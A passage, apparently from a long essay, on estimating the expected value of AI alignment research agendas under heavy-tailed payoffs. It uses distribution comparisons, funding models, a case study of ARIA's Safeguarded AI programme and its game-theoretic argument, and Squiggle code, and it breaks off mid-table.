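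The five-tier ladder behaves the same way. Above "nothing usable", each tier is worth ten times as much as the one below it and is between a quarter and two-fifths as likely, so the contributions rise from 0.25 to 1, 4 and 10. The total would grow without limit if this pattern continued, but it stops at a general guarantee because no tier lies above that.

*Unravelling the Mystery of Distributions of Impact*, a research proposal from the charity analysts SoGive, describes how an estimator might choose between a lognormal and a power law. An outcome that is the product of many similar processes suggests a lognormal, while a process that looks the same at every scale suggests a power law.

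Data are rarely enough to choose between a Pareto and a lognormal distribution, because both can fit the ordinary outcomes. SoGive generated data from a Pareto distribution, kept only the values up to the 99th percentile, and fitted a lognormal to them. At the 99.9th percentile, the Pareto value was 189 times the lognormal one, and at the 99.999th it was more than 10,000 times as large.

The gap depends on the curves and how they are fitted, but it can change the conclusion. A Pareto distribution with the same median and 95th percentile as the lognormal with σ = 2 has α = 0.7. A forecaster who gave only those two percentiles would have an expected value of 7.39 with the lognormal and no finite expected value with the Pareto.

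### Why a change in probability has a limit

Payoffs from alignment research measured as changes in the probability of catastrophe cannot follow a Pareto distribution with no finite mean. If the starting risk is 10%, the largest possible benefit is 10 percentage points, so the mean cannot exceed that.

The limit also matters for distributions that have a finite mean. Suppose an agenda's median benefit is 0.01 percentage points and its payoff is lognormal with σ = 3. The mean is then 0.90 points, but about 1% of the outcomes exceed 10 points, which is impossible. Counting each of those as 10 points cuts the mean to about 0.33. Ignoring the limit would therefore overstate the agenda's value almost threefold because of 1% of the outcomes.

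Technical progress can be heavy-tailed even if its payoff is not. A tenfold reduction in risk removes 90% of the danger, so all further progress can remove only the other 10%. The benefit could therefore level off even if technical progress followed a Pareto distribution with no finite mean. Benefits far below the limit can still be very unequal, however. In the example, the top 1% of outcomes account for nearly a third of the capped mean.

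The problem of infinite or enormous means can arise again from W, the difference in value between a good future and a bad one. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises estimates that assign a small but "nontrivial" probability to enormous futures without much new argument for that probability. One blogger it quotes gives a 0.01% chance to a future of 10⁵² happy people, which makes the expected number of people 10⁴⁸. Cutting extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ would then save 10²⁸ lives in expectation.

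A funder choosing between two alignment agendas can usually avoid this dispute. If both agendas would protect the same future, W multiplies both estimates, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The funder needs to estimate W only when comparing alignment with something else, such as malaria prevention, or when comparing agendas that would lead to different kinds of future.

### Returning to a few tiers

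Decision analysts often reduce a continuous distribution to a few outcomes, because experts can supply a few percentiles more easily than a whole curve. Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, compared rules for doing this. The most accurate rule gives a probability of 0.185 to the 5th percentile, 0.63 to the median and 0.185 to the 95th percentile.

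Keefer and Bodily tested the rule on 78 bell-shaped distributions with fixed upper and lower limits. The rule's estimates of the mean were off by 0.02% on average and 0.07% at worst. A traditional project-planning formula, which uses the most likely value and the two extremes, was off by 42% on average.

The three-point rule does much worse on strongly skewed payoffs. For the lognormal with a median of 1 and σ = 2, it gives

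0.185 × 0.037 + 0.63 × 1 + 0.185 × 26.8 ≈ 5.6

The true mean is 7.39, so the rule misses about a quarter of the value.

| σ | True mean | Three-point estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.62 | −1.5% |
| 1.5 | 3.08 | 2.83 | −8% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 5.60 | −24% |
| 3 | 90 | 26 | −71% |

Keefer and Bodily reported the errors for σ up to 1.5 and called it "imprudent" to use a three-point rule on a highly skewed distribution, even if the analyst wants only the mean and variance. As σ increases, the rule's estimate of the variance becomes inaccurate before its estimate of the mean does. At σ = 1, the mean is nearly right, but the rule understates the variance by 37%.

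Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, extended the tests to about 2,800 distribution shapes and found that errors generally grew as distributions became more skewed or had fatter tails. They also describe a rule, heavily used in the oil and gas industry, that puts weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The rule comes from a 1972 internal Exxon memo, and the first person to publish it warned against using it for highly skewed lognormals. For a lognormal with median 1 and σ = 2, it would give a mean of 4.3 instead of 7.39.

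An estimator can preserve the mean by dividing the curve into tiers and giving each tier its average value. The table does this for the lognormal with σ = 2. The last column shows the result of instead valuing each tier at its lower edge, the least a programme must achieve to enter it.

| Range of values | Probability | Average value in the range | Contribution to the mean | Contribution at the lower edge |
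|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 12.5% | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 37.5% | 0.43 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 1 to 10 | 37.5% | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 to 100 | 11.4% | 27 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Above 100 | 1.1% | 264 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Total | 100% | | 7.4 | 2.6 |

Valuing each tier at its lower edge understates the total by almost two-thirds. This mistake is easy to make with an outcome ladder, because tiers are usually defined by the minimum result that qualifies. The top tier needs the most care, because its lower edge is 100 but its average is 264.

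Replacing each range with its average preserves the mean, but Hammond and Bickel note that it always understates the variance, because it removes the variation within each range. Using only a few tiers can also hide a threshold that matters to the decision. For example, an agenda might be worth funding only if it has some chance of a payoff above 50. The three-point rule puts that chance at zero, while the lognormal curve puts it at 2.5%.

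### Hits-based giving

A funder who expects heavy tails will accept many failures. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. He suspected that a small number of enormous successes accounted for a large share of philanthropy's total impact. If nine grants in ten produce nothing, the tenth has to be worth more than ten times the cost of a grant for the programme's value to exceed its cost.

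In a newsletter from late 2025, Klemin listed hits-based giving among the concepts still "essential" to grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called. But middle-risk opportunities can be as cost-effective as high-risk attempts to reduce catastrophic risks, according to a summary of the funder's lessons by fundsforNGOs (2025).

A short track record is weak evidence about whether hits-based giving works. *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed studying how often Open Philanthropy's grants succeed. If 2% of grants become hits, a funder who makes 50 of them has a 36% chance of seeing none. Counting hits is even harder in alignment because nobody can observe a catastrophe that research prevented.

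A simple mathematical model takes the hits-based outlook to its limit by counting only the best project in each cause area. It treats each grant as an independent draw from an exponential distribution with mean v. The expected value of the best of n grants is

v × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The tenth grant therefore adds only a tenth as much as the first. To get the most from a budget, the funder makes v ÷ n equal across areas, so each area's share of the grants is proportional to its v. With means of 5, 3 and 2, the areas receive 50%, 30% and 20%. A funder who added up the value of every project would give everything to the first area.

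However, the exponential distribution has a fairly light tail, and its top 1% of outcomes supply less than 6% of the mean. With Pareto payoffs and many grants, the best result grows roughly as n^(1/α), so extra grants keep more of their value. An area's share of the grants is then proportional to v^(α/(α − 1)). For α = 1.5 the exponent is 3, and the same three areas receive 78%, 17% and 5%. Heavier tails make this funder concentrate more because the best project supplies most of the total.

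Counting only the best project makes sense when agendas would solve the same problem, since a second general guarantee would add little to the first. It works badly for partial results such as a secure operating system and a test for hidden goals, because these protect against different failures and the model would include only one of them.

### When intermediate tiers change a ranking

Heavy tails strengthen the case for the binary model. If full success accounts for 95% of an agenda's expected value, describing the other 5% in detail will rarely affect a funding decision.

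Suppose a binary model ranks agenda A above agenda B. Let T be the expected value each gets from full success and R the expected value it gets from everything else. Including the intermediate tiers reverses the ranking only if

R(B) − R(A) > T(A) − T(B)

B's advantage in partial results has to exceed A's advantage in full success.

If partial results supply no more than 5% of the total for either agenda, this can happen only when the two values of T are within about 5% of each other. Forecasters can rarely estimate a small chance of full success that precisely. A factor-of-two error in that chance would matter far more than anything on the lower tiers.

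Including partial results changes the ranking of two agendas only if the agendas differ in how much of their value comes from partial results, and their chances of full success are close enough for that difference to matter. If partial results supply half the value of both agendas, including them doubles both estimates and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The agenda in the five-tier example gets 10 from the general guarantee and 5.25 from lower tiers, for a total of 15.25. Suppose a rival agenda has only a 0.7% chance of the same guarantee but is better at producing components, so it gets 7 from full success and 9.5 from partial results, for a total of 16.5. The first agenda ranks higher in a binary model, which counts only full success, but the rival ranks higher in the five-tier model, which also counts partial results.

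The value of extra funding has to be estimated separately from the value of the whole agenda, because funding changes some probabilities more than others. Another £500,000 might raise the chance of a useful component by five percentage points and leave the chance of a general guarantee almost unchanged. The component could then account for most of the value of the extra money, even if it accounts for little of the agenda's total value. Christiano's estimate for ARC covers several years of the centre's work, so it can't show what one more researcher would add.

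### Evidence that research impact is heavy-tailed

The best available data on research impact concern science in general. In *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026) used the bibliographic database OpenAlex to study about 4,400 researchers at 20 institutes. They chose institutes that each specialise in one field, to limit differences in publishing habits. For each researcher, they compared two consecutive five-year periods on three measures: number of publications, average citations per publication, and citations of the most-cited publication.

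A small fraction of the researchers accounted for a disproportionate share of publications and citations. Researchers who published a lot in the first period tended to do so again in the second, but their average citations were much less stable. Past results also weakly predicted exceptional publications.

Payoffs can turn out to be heavy-tailed even when funders had no basis for choosing between agendas beforehand. Suppose 100 agendas each have a 1% chance of a payoff of 1,000. On average one succeeds and supplies all the value, but every agenda had the same expected payoff of 10 when the funder had to decide. Careful selection helps only if funders can see in advance that some agendas have better prospects than others, and even then the highest estimate tends to be an overestimate.

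Sorzano and Pueche-Granados then searched for the allocation that would have scored best in the second period. Their best fixed rule concentrated the money as strongly as they allowed, and their best lottery funded only five of the roughly 4,400 researchers. They attribute this to heavy-tailed returns combined with partly predictable performance.

Most of this concentration comes from how Sorzano and Pueche-Granados scored the allocations. They multiplied each researcher's share of the budget by a percentile rank between 0 and 1 and added up the results. Doubling a grant therefore always doubles its credited value, so giving more to the researchers with the best prospects always raises the total. Percentile ranks also remove the heavy tail, because the most-cited researcher at an institute ranks barely above the next, however many more citations that person has, so the same concentration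 would appear with thin-tailed outcomes. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados acknowledge research showing that extra funding eventually brings diminishing returns, and they recommend a lottery that favours strong records but leaves others a chance.

The study therefore provides good evidence that citations are unequal and moderately predictable. It provides little evidence about how unequal the value of alignment agendas is, because citations differ from that value in several ways:

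- Attention feeds on itself. Researchers cite the paper that others cite, so a slightly better paper can collect far more citations than its nearest rival.
- Citations have no upper limit, while a reduction in risk does.
- A citation count can't be negative. A method that gives developers false confidence, or speeds up dangerous systems, may be cited very widely.
- Being first earns credit even if another team was a month behind, although the world would have lost only a month.
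- A safety technique has most of its value when developers use it. A verified component could protect many systems and earn few academic citations.

These differences don't all have the same effect. A rarely cited result could prevent a catastrophe, and the true distribution would then be even more unequal than the distribution of citations. An estimator can reasonably assume a wide spread for ambitious agendas, but no citation study justifies choosing σ = 3 over σ = 2, and that choice multiplies the mean by 12.

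### The heavy tail of harm

Every distribution so far excludes negative values. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that this assumption is unsafe. Supporters of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways to do good, often claim that the best interventions achieve orders of magnitude more than average ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea think the usual arguments for that claim also support a heavy negative tail, where the worst interventions do orders of magnitude more harm than ordinary bad ones.

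They add three arguments of their own. One is that a project can crowd out a better one. If a funded team takes on an important problem, a more competent team may stay away. If the funded team then fails where the other would have succeeded, the loss is as large as the success would have been. This could apply to alignment, where a few well-funded groups might define a whole line of research. The risk is smaller for a problem that nobody else was likely to attempt.

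Another argument is that effectiveness is typically the product of many independent factors, so it should vary at least as widely as a lognormal. This supports large differences in size, but a product of positive numbers is never negative. A heavy tail of harm requires at least one factor that can change sign. In alignment, that factor might be whether developers respond to a safety technique with more caution or faster deployment.

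The third argument is that before anyone has studied an intervention, its possible effects range over many orders of magnitude, and Kokotajlo and Oprea see no reason to assume that none of them are negative. So anyone who claims that a project can at worst waste money also needs evidence for that claim.

A long tail of harm can outweigh a high chance of doing good. Suppose an agenda has a 90% chance of a benefit with a median of 1 and σ = 2, and a 10% chance of a harm with the same median size but σ = 3. Its expected value is

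0.9 × 7.39 − 0.1 × 90 ≈ −2.4

Nine in ten outcomes are good, and the typical harm is no larger than the typical benefit, but the expected value is negative. Kokotajlo and Oprea draw the same conclusion about whole classes of intervention. They reject MacAskill's earlier claim that a class is approximately as valuable as its best member, because its worst member may matter just as much.

Harm measured as a change in probability also has a limit, but that limit may be much further away. If the starting risk is 10%, research can lower it by at most 10 percentage points but could in principle raise it by up to 90. A lower estimate of the starting risk therefore reduces the largest possible benefit and raises the largest possible harm.

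Forum readers of *Counterproductive Altruism* applied its argument to AI safety. One commenter claimed that the two or three leading AI companies all grew out of concern about AI safety, and another saw harmful tails everywhere in the field. The reply was that the same researchers might otherwise have worked at Google or Meta, with less of a safety culture. They disagree about what would have happened without the safety movement, which determines whether one of the movement's largest effects belongs in the upper or lower tail.

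## How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme values intermediate results

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to build the kind of guarantees Ammann and Dickson disagree about. In its programme thesis, ARIA explains what the programme will attempt, why, and what success would look like. In successive versions, it also assigns values to several results short of full success, so a reader can compare these values with an outcome ladder.

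### A gatekeeper and three demonstrations

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) based the original plan on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI act only within agreed safety limits. He wanted an alternative to testing because evaluators can ask a model only a finite set of questions, and a clean result gives little confidence about the rest. A gatekeeper would instead bound the probability of an unsafe outcome across an infinite family of starting conditions.

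For a power grid, the process would have four steps:

1. AI models help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of harm, and people audit both.
2. A training process turns a powerful AI model into a grid controller that is easy to verify.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A small, formally verified program checks the proof, and the operator deploys the controller only if the proof passes.

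One sample specification requires the controller to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to refute one objection.

| Technical area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications, with a language and checker for proofs |
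| Machine learning | Even with a specification, an AI that provably meets it would not be economically competitive | A controller with verified safety bounds that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation |
| Applications | Even if such systems existed, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead | An organisation that uses one in production |

He wrote that success with any of these demonstrations would make the programme valuable, and that success with all three would show a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI. He gave no separate value for succeeding with two.

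The chance of a partial success depends heavily on whether the areas rely on one another. Suppose each of the three areas has a 50% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 87.5% and the chance of all three is 12.5%. But Dalrymple planned for the applications teams to use tools from the other areas, and for the machine-learning work to use the proof checker. If each area can succeed only after the one before it, with a 50% chance at each stage, the chance of all three is still 12.5%, but the chance of at least one falls to 50%.

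The nearest thing to an outcome ladder in the 2024 thesis is a criterion for choosing applications. A suitable problem comes in five sizes:

- almost trivial
- tractable but tricky
- useful in practice but routine for existing methods
- at the limit of what seems practical
- large enough to be a "game-changer"

An outsider could check which size a team had reached, but the theory work had no such test. Dalrymple planned to judge it largely by how much the funded researchers built on one another's results, which they could do without producing anything that outsiders use.

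Dalrymple later relaxed the standard for the machine-learning area. He had previously wanted sound bounds, but in the revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024) he accepted estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit, provided the method includes adversarial training. The subtitle also changed, from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "Constructing safety by design". Anyone who raised their estimate of the probability of success after this revision should also have lowered the value they assigned to success.

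### Money and misuse

By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds in present value. He also wanted application areas with benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. These figures are consistent, since £200 million a year forever, discounted at 5.33%, has a present value of about £3.75 billion.

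The £3.75 billion is the value of full deployment, which would come after the programme. A proof of concept only makes deployment more likely, so its value is £3.75 billion multiplied by the increase in the probability of deployment.

In the thesis, Dalrymple also expected successful machine-learning work to reduce the risk of accidents but make AI misuse substantially easier. He therefore wanted a single secure institution to do the work and to review anything it released. An outcome ladder for this area would need to subtract the expected harm of a leak from the value of its upper tiers.

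### The game between two developers

Dalrymple's highest ambition was a global scientific consensus that developers could use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. These systems would eventually have to protect humanity from rogue AIs well enough that the remaining risk was acceptable. They would have to reach that point in less than 15 years and, in the meantime, yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. He argued that rival developers could rationally agree to cooperate under these conditions.

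An appendix supports this argument with a two-player game. Each player chooses either mainstream development or a safe design, which means accepting the limits until the dangerous period ends. The game has eight possible outcomes, depending on whether a player wins or loses the race, whether the resulting AI is safe by design or mainstream, and whether there is an accident or an aligned AI.

All four outcomes with an accident are worth 0. Winning with an aligned mainstream system is worth 1, and losing to one is worth 0.10. The value of a safe design depends on how long the limits last. Suppose safe systems yield a fraction α₀ of the normal economic value for T years and the full value afterwards. If value one year later counts for γ times as much, the retained share of the total is

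α = γ^T + α₀(1 − γ^T)

This is the simplified form of Dalrymple's original formula, which divides the discounted value under the limits by the discounted value without them. He set the discount rate at 5.33%, the US federal funds rate at the time, so γ = 1 ÷ 1.0533. For a successful programme he used T = 10 and α₀ = 16.9%:

α = 0.595 + 0.169 × 0.405 ≈ 0.66

This matches the 66% in the thesis. Of those 66 percentage points, 7 come from safe systems earning money during the ten years and 59 come from the period after the limits end. Finishing sooner therefore matters much more in this model than earning more during those years.

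An aligned safe design is therefore worth 0.66 to the winner. It is worth 0.65 to the loser, because Dalrymple assumed that the benefits would be shared among nations. The remaining assumptions are probabilities:

- An accident has a 0.6% chance with a safe design and a 50% chance with a mainstream one.
- Players who make the same choice are equally likely to win.
- A player who chooses safety has a 5% chance of beating one who doesn't.

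If both choose mainstream development, each can expect 0.5 × (1 + 0.10) ÷ 2, or about 0.28. The same method gives the other expected values.

| A player's choice | If the other chooses safe | If the other chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by making the choice they expect from the other, whether that is safety (0.66 against 0.51) or mainstream development (0.28 against 0.08). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag and settle for hares if they don't trust one another.

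Technical success makes cooperation rational but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who distrust each other can still end up in the mainstream race. With these payoffs, a player should choose safety only if there is more than about a 57% chance that the other will too.

Dalrymple expected the programme to change the game by changing the players' beliefs. He estimated that players currently believe the research would take 30 years, with 3% of normal value in the meantime, and that after a successful programme they would believe it would take 13 years, with 6%. The table applies his formula to both sets of beliefs, to his stated conditions for consensus, and to what he thought the reality would be.

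| Case | Years | Value available meanwhile (α₀) | Retained value (α) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| Limits stated for consensus | 15 | 5% | 49% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Perception after success | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt |
| Reality after success | 10 | 16.9% | 66% | Stag hunt |

In a deadlock, both players would rather race than cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would gain from cooperating, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. With Dalrymple's other assumptions, the deadlock becomes a prisoner's dilemma at α = 28%, and cooperation becomes rational at about 51%. A path that took exactly 15 years and yielded exactly 5% would therefore fall just short of making cooperation rational.

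This part of the programme's value comes almost entirely from crossing a threshold. Suppose the research persuaded everyone that the path would take 16 years, rather than 30, and yield 6% of normal value. Retained value would double to 47%, but racing would still be each player's best choice. Cooperation would become rational if the path were three years shorter, at 13 years. The economic benefits have no such threshold, since a safer electricity grid is useful even if no developers reach an agreement.

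### Where the 50% comes from

The 50% chance of an accident reflects ignorance. Dalrymple measured the distance between an accident and an aligned AI by their difference in value, and looked for the "least confident" probability, the one whose greatest possible distance from the truth is smallest. He rejected the common argument that two possibilities should each get half when there is no evidence, because it assumes that the two outcomes are interchangeable.

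An estimate that assumes an accident probability of p is furthest off if an accident is actually certain or impossible. The error in those cases is proportional to 1 − p and p respectively, so the largest possible error is smallest at p = 50%.

This argument works only because the model has no intermediate outcome. Suppose a partial accident were also possible, and worth exactly half as much as an aligned AI. The rule would then require only that a full accident and an aligned AI be equally likely. Each could have any probability from 0 to 50%, with the remaining probability on the partial accident.

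The result also depends on the 50% chance of a mainstream accident. With a retained value of 66%, cooperation stops being rational if that chance is below about 34%. Dalrymple tested the game's sensitivity to this probability using a discount rate of 1%, which gives the distant future more weight and lowers the threshold to about 9%.

If the chance of a mainstream accident were 6.5%, the midpoint of Dalrymple's January 2026 estimate of extinction risk (5–8%), the game would become a prisoner's dilemma at either discount rate. A player facing a safe opponent would get 0.92 from racing and 0.66 from cooperating. A higher figure could be justified because accidents could include disasters short of extinction, but at the original discount rate it would have to be about five times as high before cooperating with a safe opponent was better than racing.

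### Values without probabilities

The 2024 thesis gives probabilities for accidents and for winning the race, but neither it nor the thesis that replaced it in 2026 gives a probability that any technical area will succeed. Both describe intermediate results and attach some values to them, so they provide part of an outcome ladder. Neither is a probabilistic estimate of the programme, because both lack the probabilities needed to calculate an expected value.

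The lack of probabilities in the thesis matters most for the programme's highest ambition, which is to move players from a race to cooperation. In the game, that move is worth 0.38 to each player. The programme's expected value is therefore 0.038 per player if it has a 10% chance of causing the move, and 0.00038 if the chance is 0.1%.

The economic figures allow a break-even calculation. If full deployment in one domain is worth £3.75 billion, the £59 million programme pays for itself if it raises the chance of deployment by 1.6 percentage points. This ignores all effects on safety and any deployment costs not already deducted from the £3.75 billion. A critic can argue that the programme's effect is smaller than this without estimating anything else.

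### The pivot

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area. It had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit institution and had run a first phase, which could fund up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. As the deadline approached, he thought it "more likely than not" that ARIA would select none of the teams, because many of the capabilities they were meant to develop would soon arrive anyway.

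Under this rule, progress that others would make anyway belongs in tier 0. Suppose a grant would give a capability a 90% chance of existing by a certain date. The grant adds 70 percentage points if the chance without it is 20%, but only 10 if that chance rises to 80%. The area lost most of its value to ARIA even though no one had shown that its technical aim was harder than expected.

Stronger general models can help write mathematical models and search for proofs, but they don't achieve everything the area was meant to demonstrate. Someone still has to train a controller, prove a bound on its behaviour, and show that it outperforms uncertified rivals. Until then, the objection that certified systems can't compete remains unanswered.

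University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were working on applications. ARIA then let the existing projects finish but cancelled the second phase, which would have funded applications in cyber-physical systems, where software interacts with physical processes. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses "might not be made openly available".

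The gatekeeper was meant to be a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. If people can get dangerous models without a gatekeeper, proving that a gatekeeper works prevents fewer disasters. ARIA's reason is therefore more about the value of the applications tier than the probability of reaching it.

### The 2026 thesis

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. She confirmed that the £18 million had moved to the scaffolding area, now called tooling. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, originally offered £14.2 million for the programme's software and interface teams.

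The tooling area is building open-source software that lets large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work. The other remaining area applies such methods to real problems, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann described progress in applications along two axes:

- Scope is the kind of system that researchers can model and verify. It runs from ordinary software to systems with concurrent processes, hardware, physical dynamics, random events and learned components.
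- Scale is how close the verified work is to real use. It runs from toy examples and isolated lemmas, through components and whole systems, to software that survives changes and attacks.

The scale axis resembles an outcome ladder, but scope and scale together don't put results in a single order. Some of Hubinger's levels can't be ranked against each other either. For example, a proof about widely used ordinary software is further along in scale but less far along in scope than a proof about a toy system with physical dynamics and a neural controller. Ammann gave no values for positions on the axes.

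Ammann also distinguished a narrow success from a deeper one. The narrow one requires credible demonstrations before the programme ends in late 2027, and a toolkit that makes them possible. The deeper one is a world in which verification is cheaper, more trusted and useful in many more fields. She expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends, so most of the value she hopes for would come too late for ARIA to measure.

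According to ARIA's thesis for Safeguarded AI, the programme could have an impact in three ways: by producing verified systems directly, giving other developers tools to build on, or changing what experts believe is achievable. These benefits overlap rather than form tiers, because one successful demonstration could produce all three.

### Targets that move every eight weeks

The first major test of the new plan is in cybersecurity. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million to test whether formal methods assisted by AI can make strong cyber defence practical at scale. ARIA gave no probability for this hypothesis, but cited a benchmark in which language models had to write verified programs from formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean, so an estimate for this tier depends heavily on the choice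 of language. Because the benchmark supplied the specifications, it did not test the work of deciding what to prove.

Each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and a separate red team then spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the team reviews the results and agrees a new target with ARIA. A project that runs from September 2026 to November 2027 has time for about eight cycles.

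Resetting the targets keeps teams from spending a year on something that a new AI model can do in a day. It also makes the programme's success harder to judge, because a team could meet all eight targets by making remarkable progress or by choosing easy ones. To define tiers that outsiders can check, ARIA could publish a fixed list of components at the start and record which ones withstand the red team's attacks, while still letting teams choose new targets.

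In its economic case for the call, ARIA estimates that cyberattacks cost the world several trillion pounds a year. It attributes 30–40% of this to attacks on code alone, without phishing, other social engineering or supply-chain compromise. On that basis, it values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more.

In the top tier, a verified component that prevented 0.01% of £1 trillion in annual losses would be worth £100 million a year, five times the call's budget. However, attackers who can't break that component may look for another way in. If nine in ten of the blocked attacks succeeded elsewhere, the benefit would fall to £10 million a year. ARIA calls adoption the programme's "ultimate test of success", but adoption alone would not show how many attacks a component had prevented.

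ARIA later backed eight projects with £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA also invited further proposals from 4 September 2026, with a first cut-off on 31 October and quarterly reviews after that.

### The record against the original plan

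The table compares the outcomes in the 2024 thesis with what has happened since.

| Outcome in the 2024 thesis | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requirements and draft models for several industries | Partly achieved by the first applications teams |
| Modelling tool and proof checker | In development, with the money fully committed |
| Certified controller that outperforms uncertified ones | ARIA cancelled the area |
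| Production use in a physical domain | ARIA cancelled the main funding phase |
| Global consensus on gatekeepers | ARIA no longer bases its plan on this |

One applications team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains. It built mathematical models of their processes, identified promising uses, and began working with industrial partners. These models could become the basis for a guarantee, but they don't provide one without a certified controller.

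ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists 22 funded theory projects. Together, they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. Most of these projects could succeed individually without their results combining into a coherent whole. Until software developers can use the combined result, the evidence supports an outcome tier for theoretical components but not one for a working platform.

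### A lower tier or a different ladder

The new cybersecurity aims could be a lower tier of the original plan. A gatekeeper needs secure software to run on, and in 2024 Dalrymple already listed resilience to rogue AI among the benefits he wanted. A verified system for containing AI agents would help anyone who later built a gatekeeper.

But the new work is valuable mainly because its results are useful without a gatekeeper. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple named in 2025 as his leading candidate for a demonstration, protects a water system from attackers whether or not anyone ever builds a gatekeeper. It doesn't require a model of the physical world or a certified neural controller. Complete success in cybersecurity would do little to answer the original objections about specifying real-world safety and training competitive systems. But it could be worth more than some of the middle tiers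 of the 2024 plan, so it shouldn't be ranked below them.

The programme's new plan has the same lowest tiers as the old one, the theory and the toolkit, but different upper tiers. An estimator should value the toolkit once, including its uses in both plans. The old upper tiers could still be reached, since Ammann hopes to move on to physical systems as the tools improve and has said there may be another call for applications in 2027. But the programme ends that year, so the chance of reaching them by then should be much lower than it was in 2024.

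Changing a programme's graded goals midway makes it easier to present any result as a success. Judging Safeguarded AI only against its 2026 aims would leave out the two cancelled demonstrations, so the record should also keep the 2024 goals and the reason for each cancellation.

The freedom to change course also has value, which a fixed set of tiers leaves out. Suppose that in 2024 the machine-learning work was worth 100 if AI companies didn't develop the same capabilities and 10 if they did, with an even chance of each, and that spending the money on tools was worth 40 either way. A funder who had to commit at the start would choose machine learning, for an expected value of 55. A funder who could wait to see what the companies did, and then switch to tools at no cost, would expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. In reality switching wasn't free, because ARIA had already paid for the first phase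 and lost time.

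## Modelling the tiers in Squiggle and Guesstimate

ARIA's theses give single figures, such as £3.75 billion for full deployment in one domain, for results that nobody can value so precisely. Guesstimate and Squiggle let an estimator enter a range instead. Guesstimate is a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges. Squiggle, developed by the non-profit Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), is a small programming language for the same kind of estimate.

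Both tools use Monte Carlo sampling. They draw a random value from each range, put the values through the formula and record the answer, repeating this thousands of times. The average of the answers approximates the expected value, and their spread shows how uncertain the result is.

Squiggle's syntax builds on Guesstimate's, according to Gooen's *Announcing Squiggle Hub* (2023). Guesstimate is easier for people who don't program, but Squiggle handles large models better, and because its models are plain text, a critic can compare two versions line by line. Squiggle's *Introduction* warns that the language probably has mathematical bugs and can't do Bayesian inference, which means revising probabilities in light of evidence.

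### The five tiers in code

The five-tier example needs three lines of Squiggle:

```
weights = [0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01]
fixed = mixture([0, 1, 10, 100, 1000], weights)
mean(fixed)
```

The first line lists the probabilities of the tiers, from nothing usable to a general guarantee. The `mixture` function combines the five values using those probabilities as weights, and `mean` returns 15.25, as in the original table. Squiggle's *Dist*, the reference page for probability distributions, says the weights should add up to 1.

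The next version replaces the four positive values with ranges:

```
toy = 0.2 to 5
component = 2 to 50
domain = 20 to 500
general = 200 to 5000

payoff = mixture([0, toy, component, domain, general], weights)
mean(payoff)
```

In Squiggle, `0.2 to 5` means a lognormal distribution with its 5th percentile at 0.2 and its 95th at 5. A lognormal can't include zero, so the "nothing usable" tier remains a plain 0.

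Each range runs from a fifth of the old value to five times that value, so the medians are unchanged. With this spread, σ is ln(25) ÷ 3.29, or about 0.98, so each lognormal's mean is 1.614 times its median.

| Tier | Probability | Median value | Mean value | Probability × mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing usable | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
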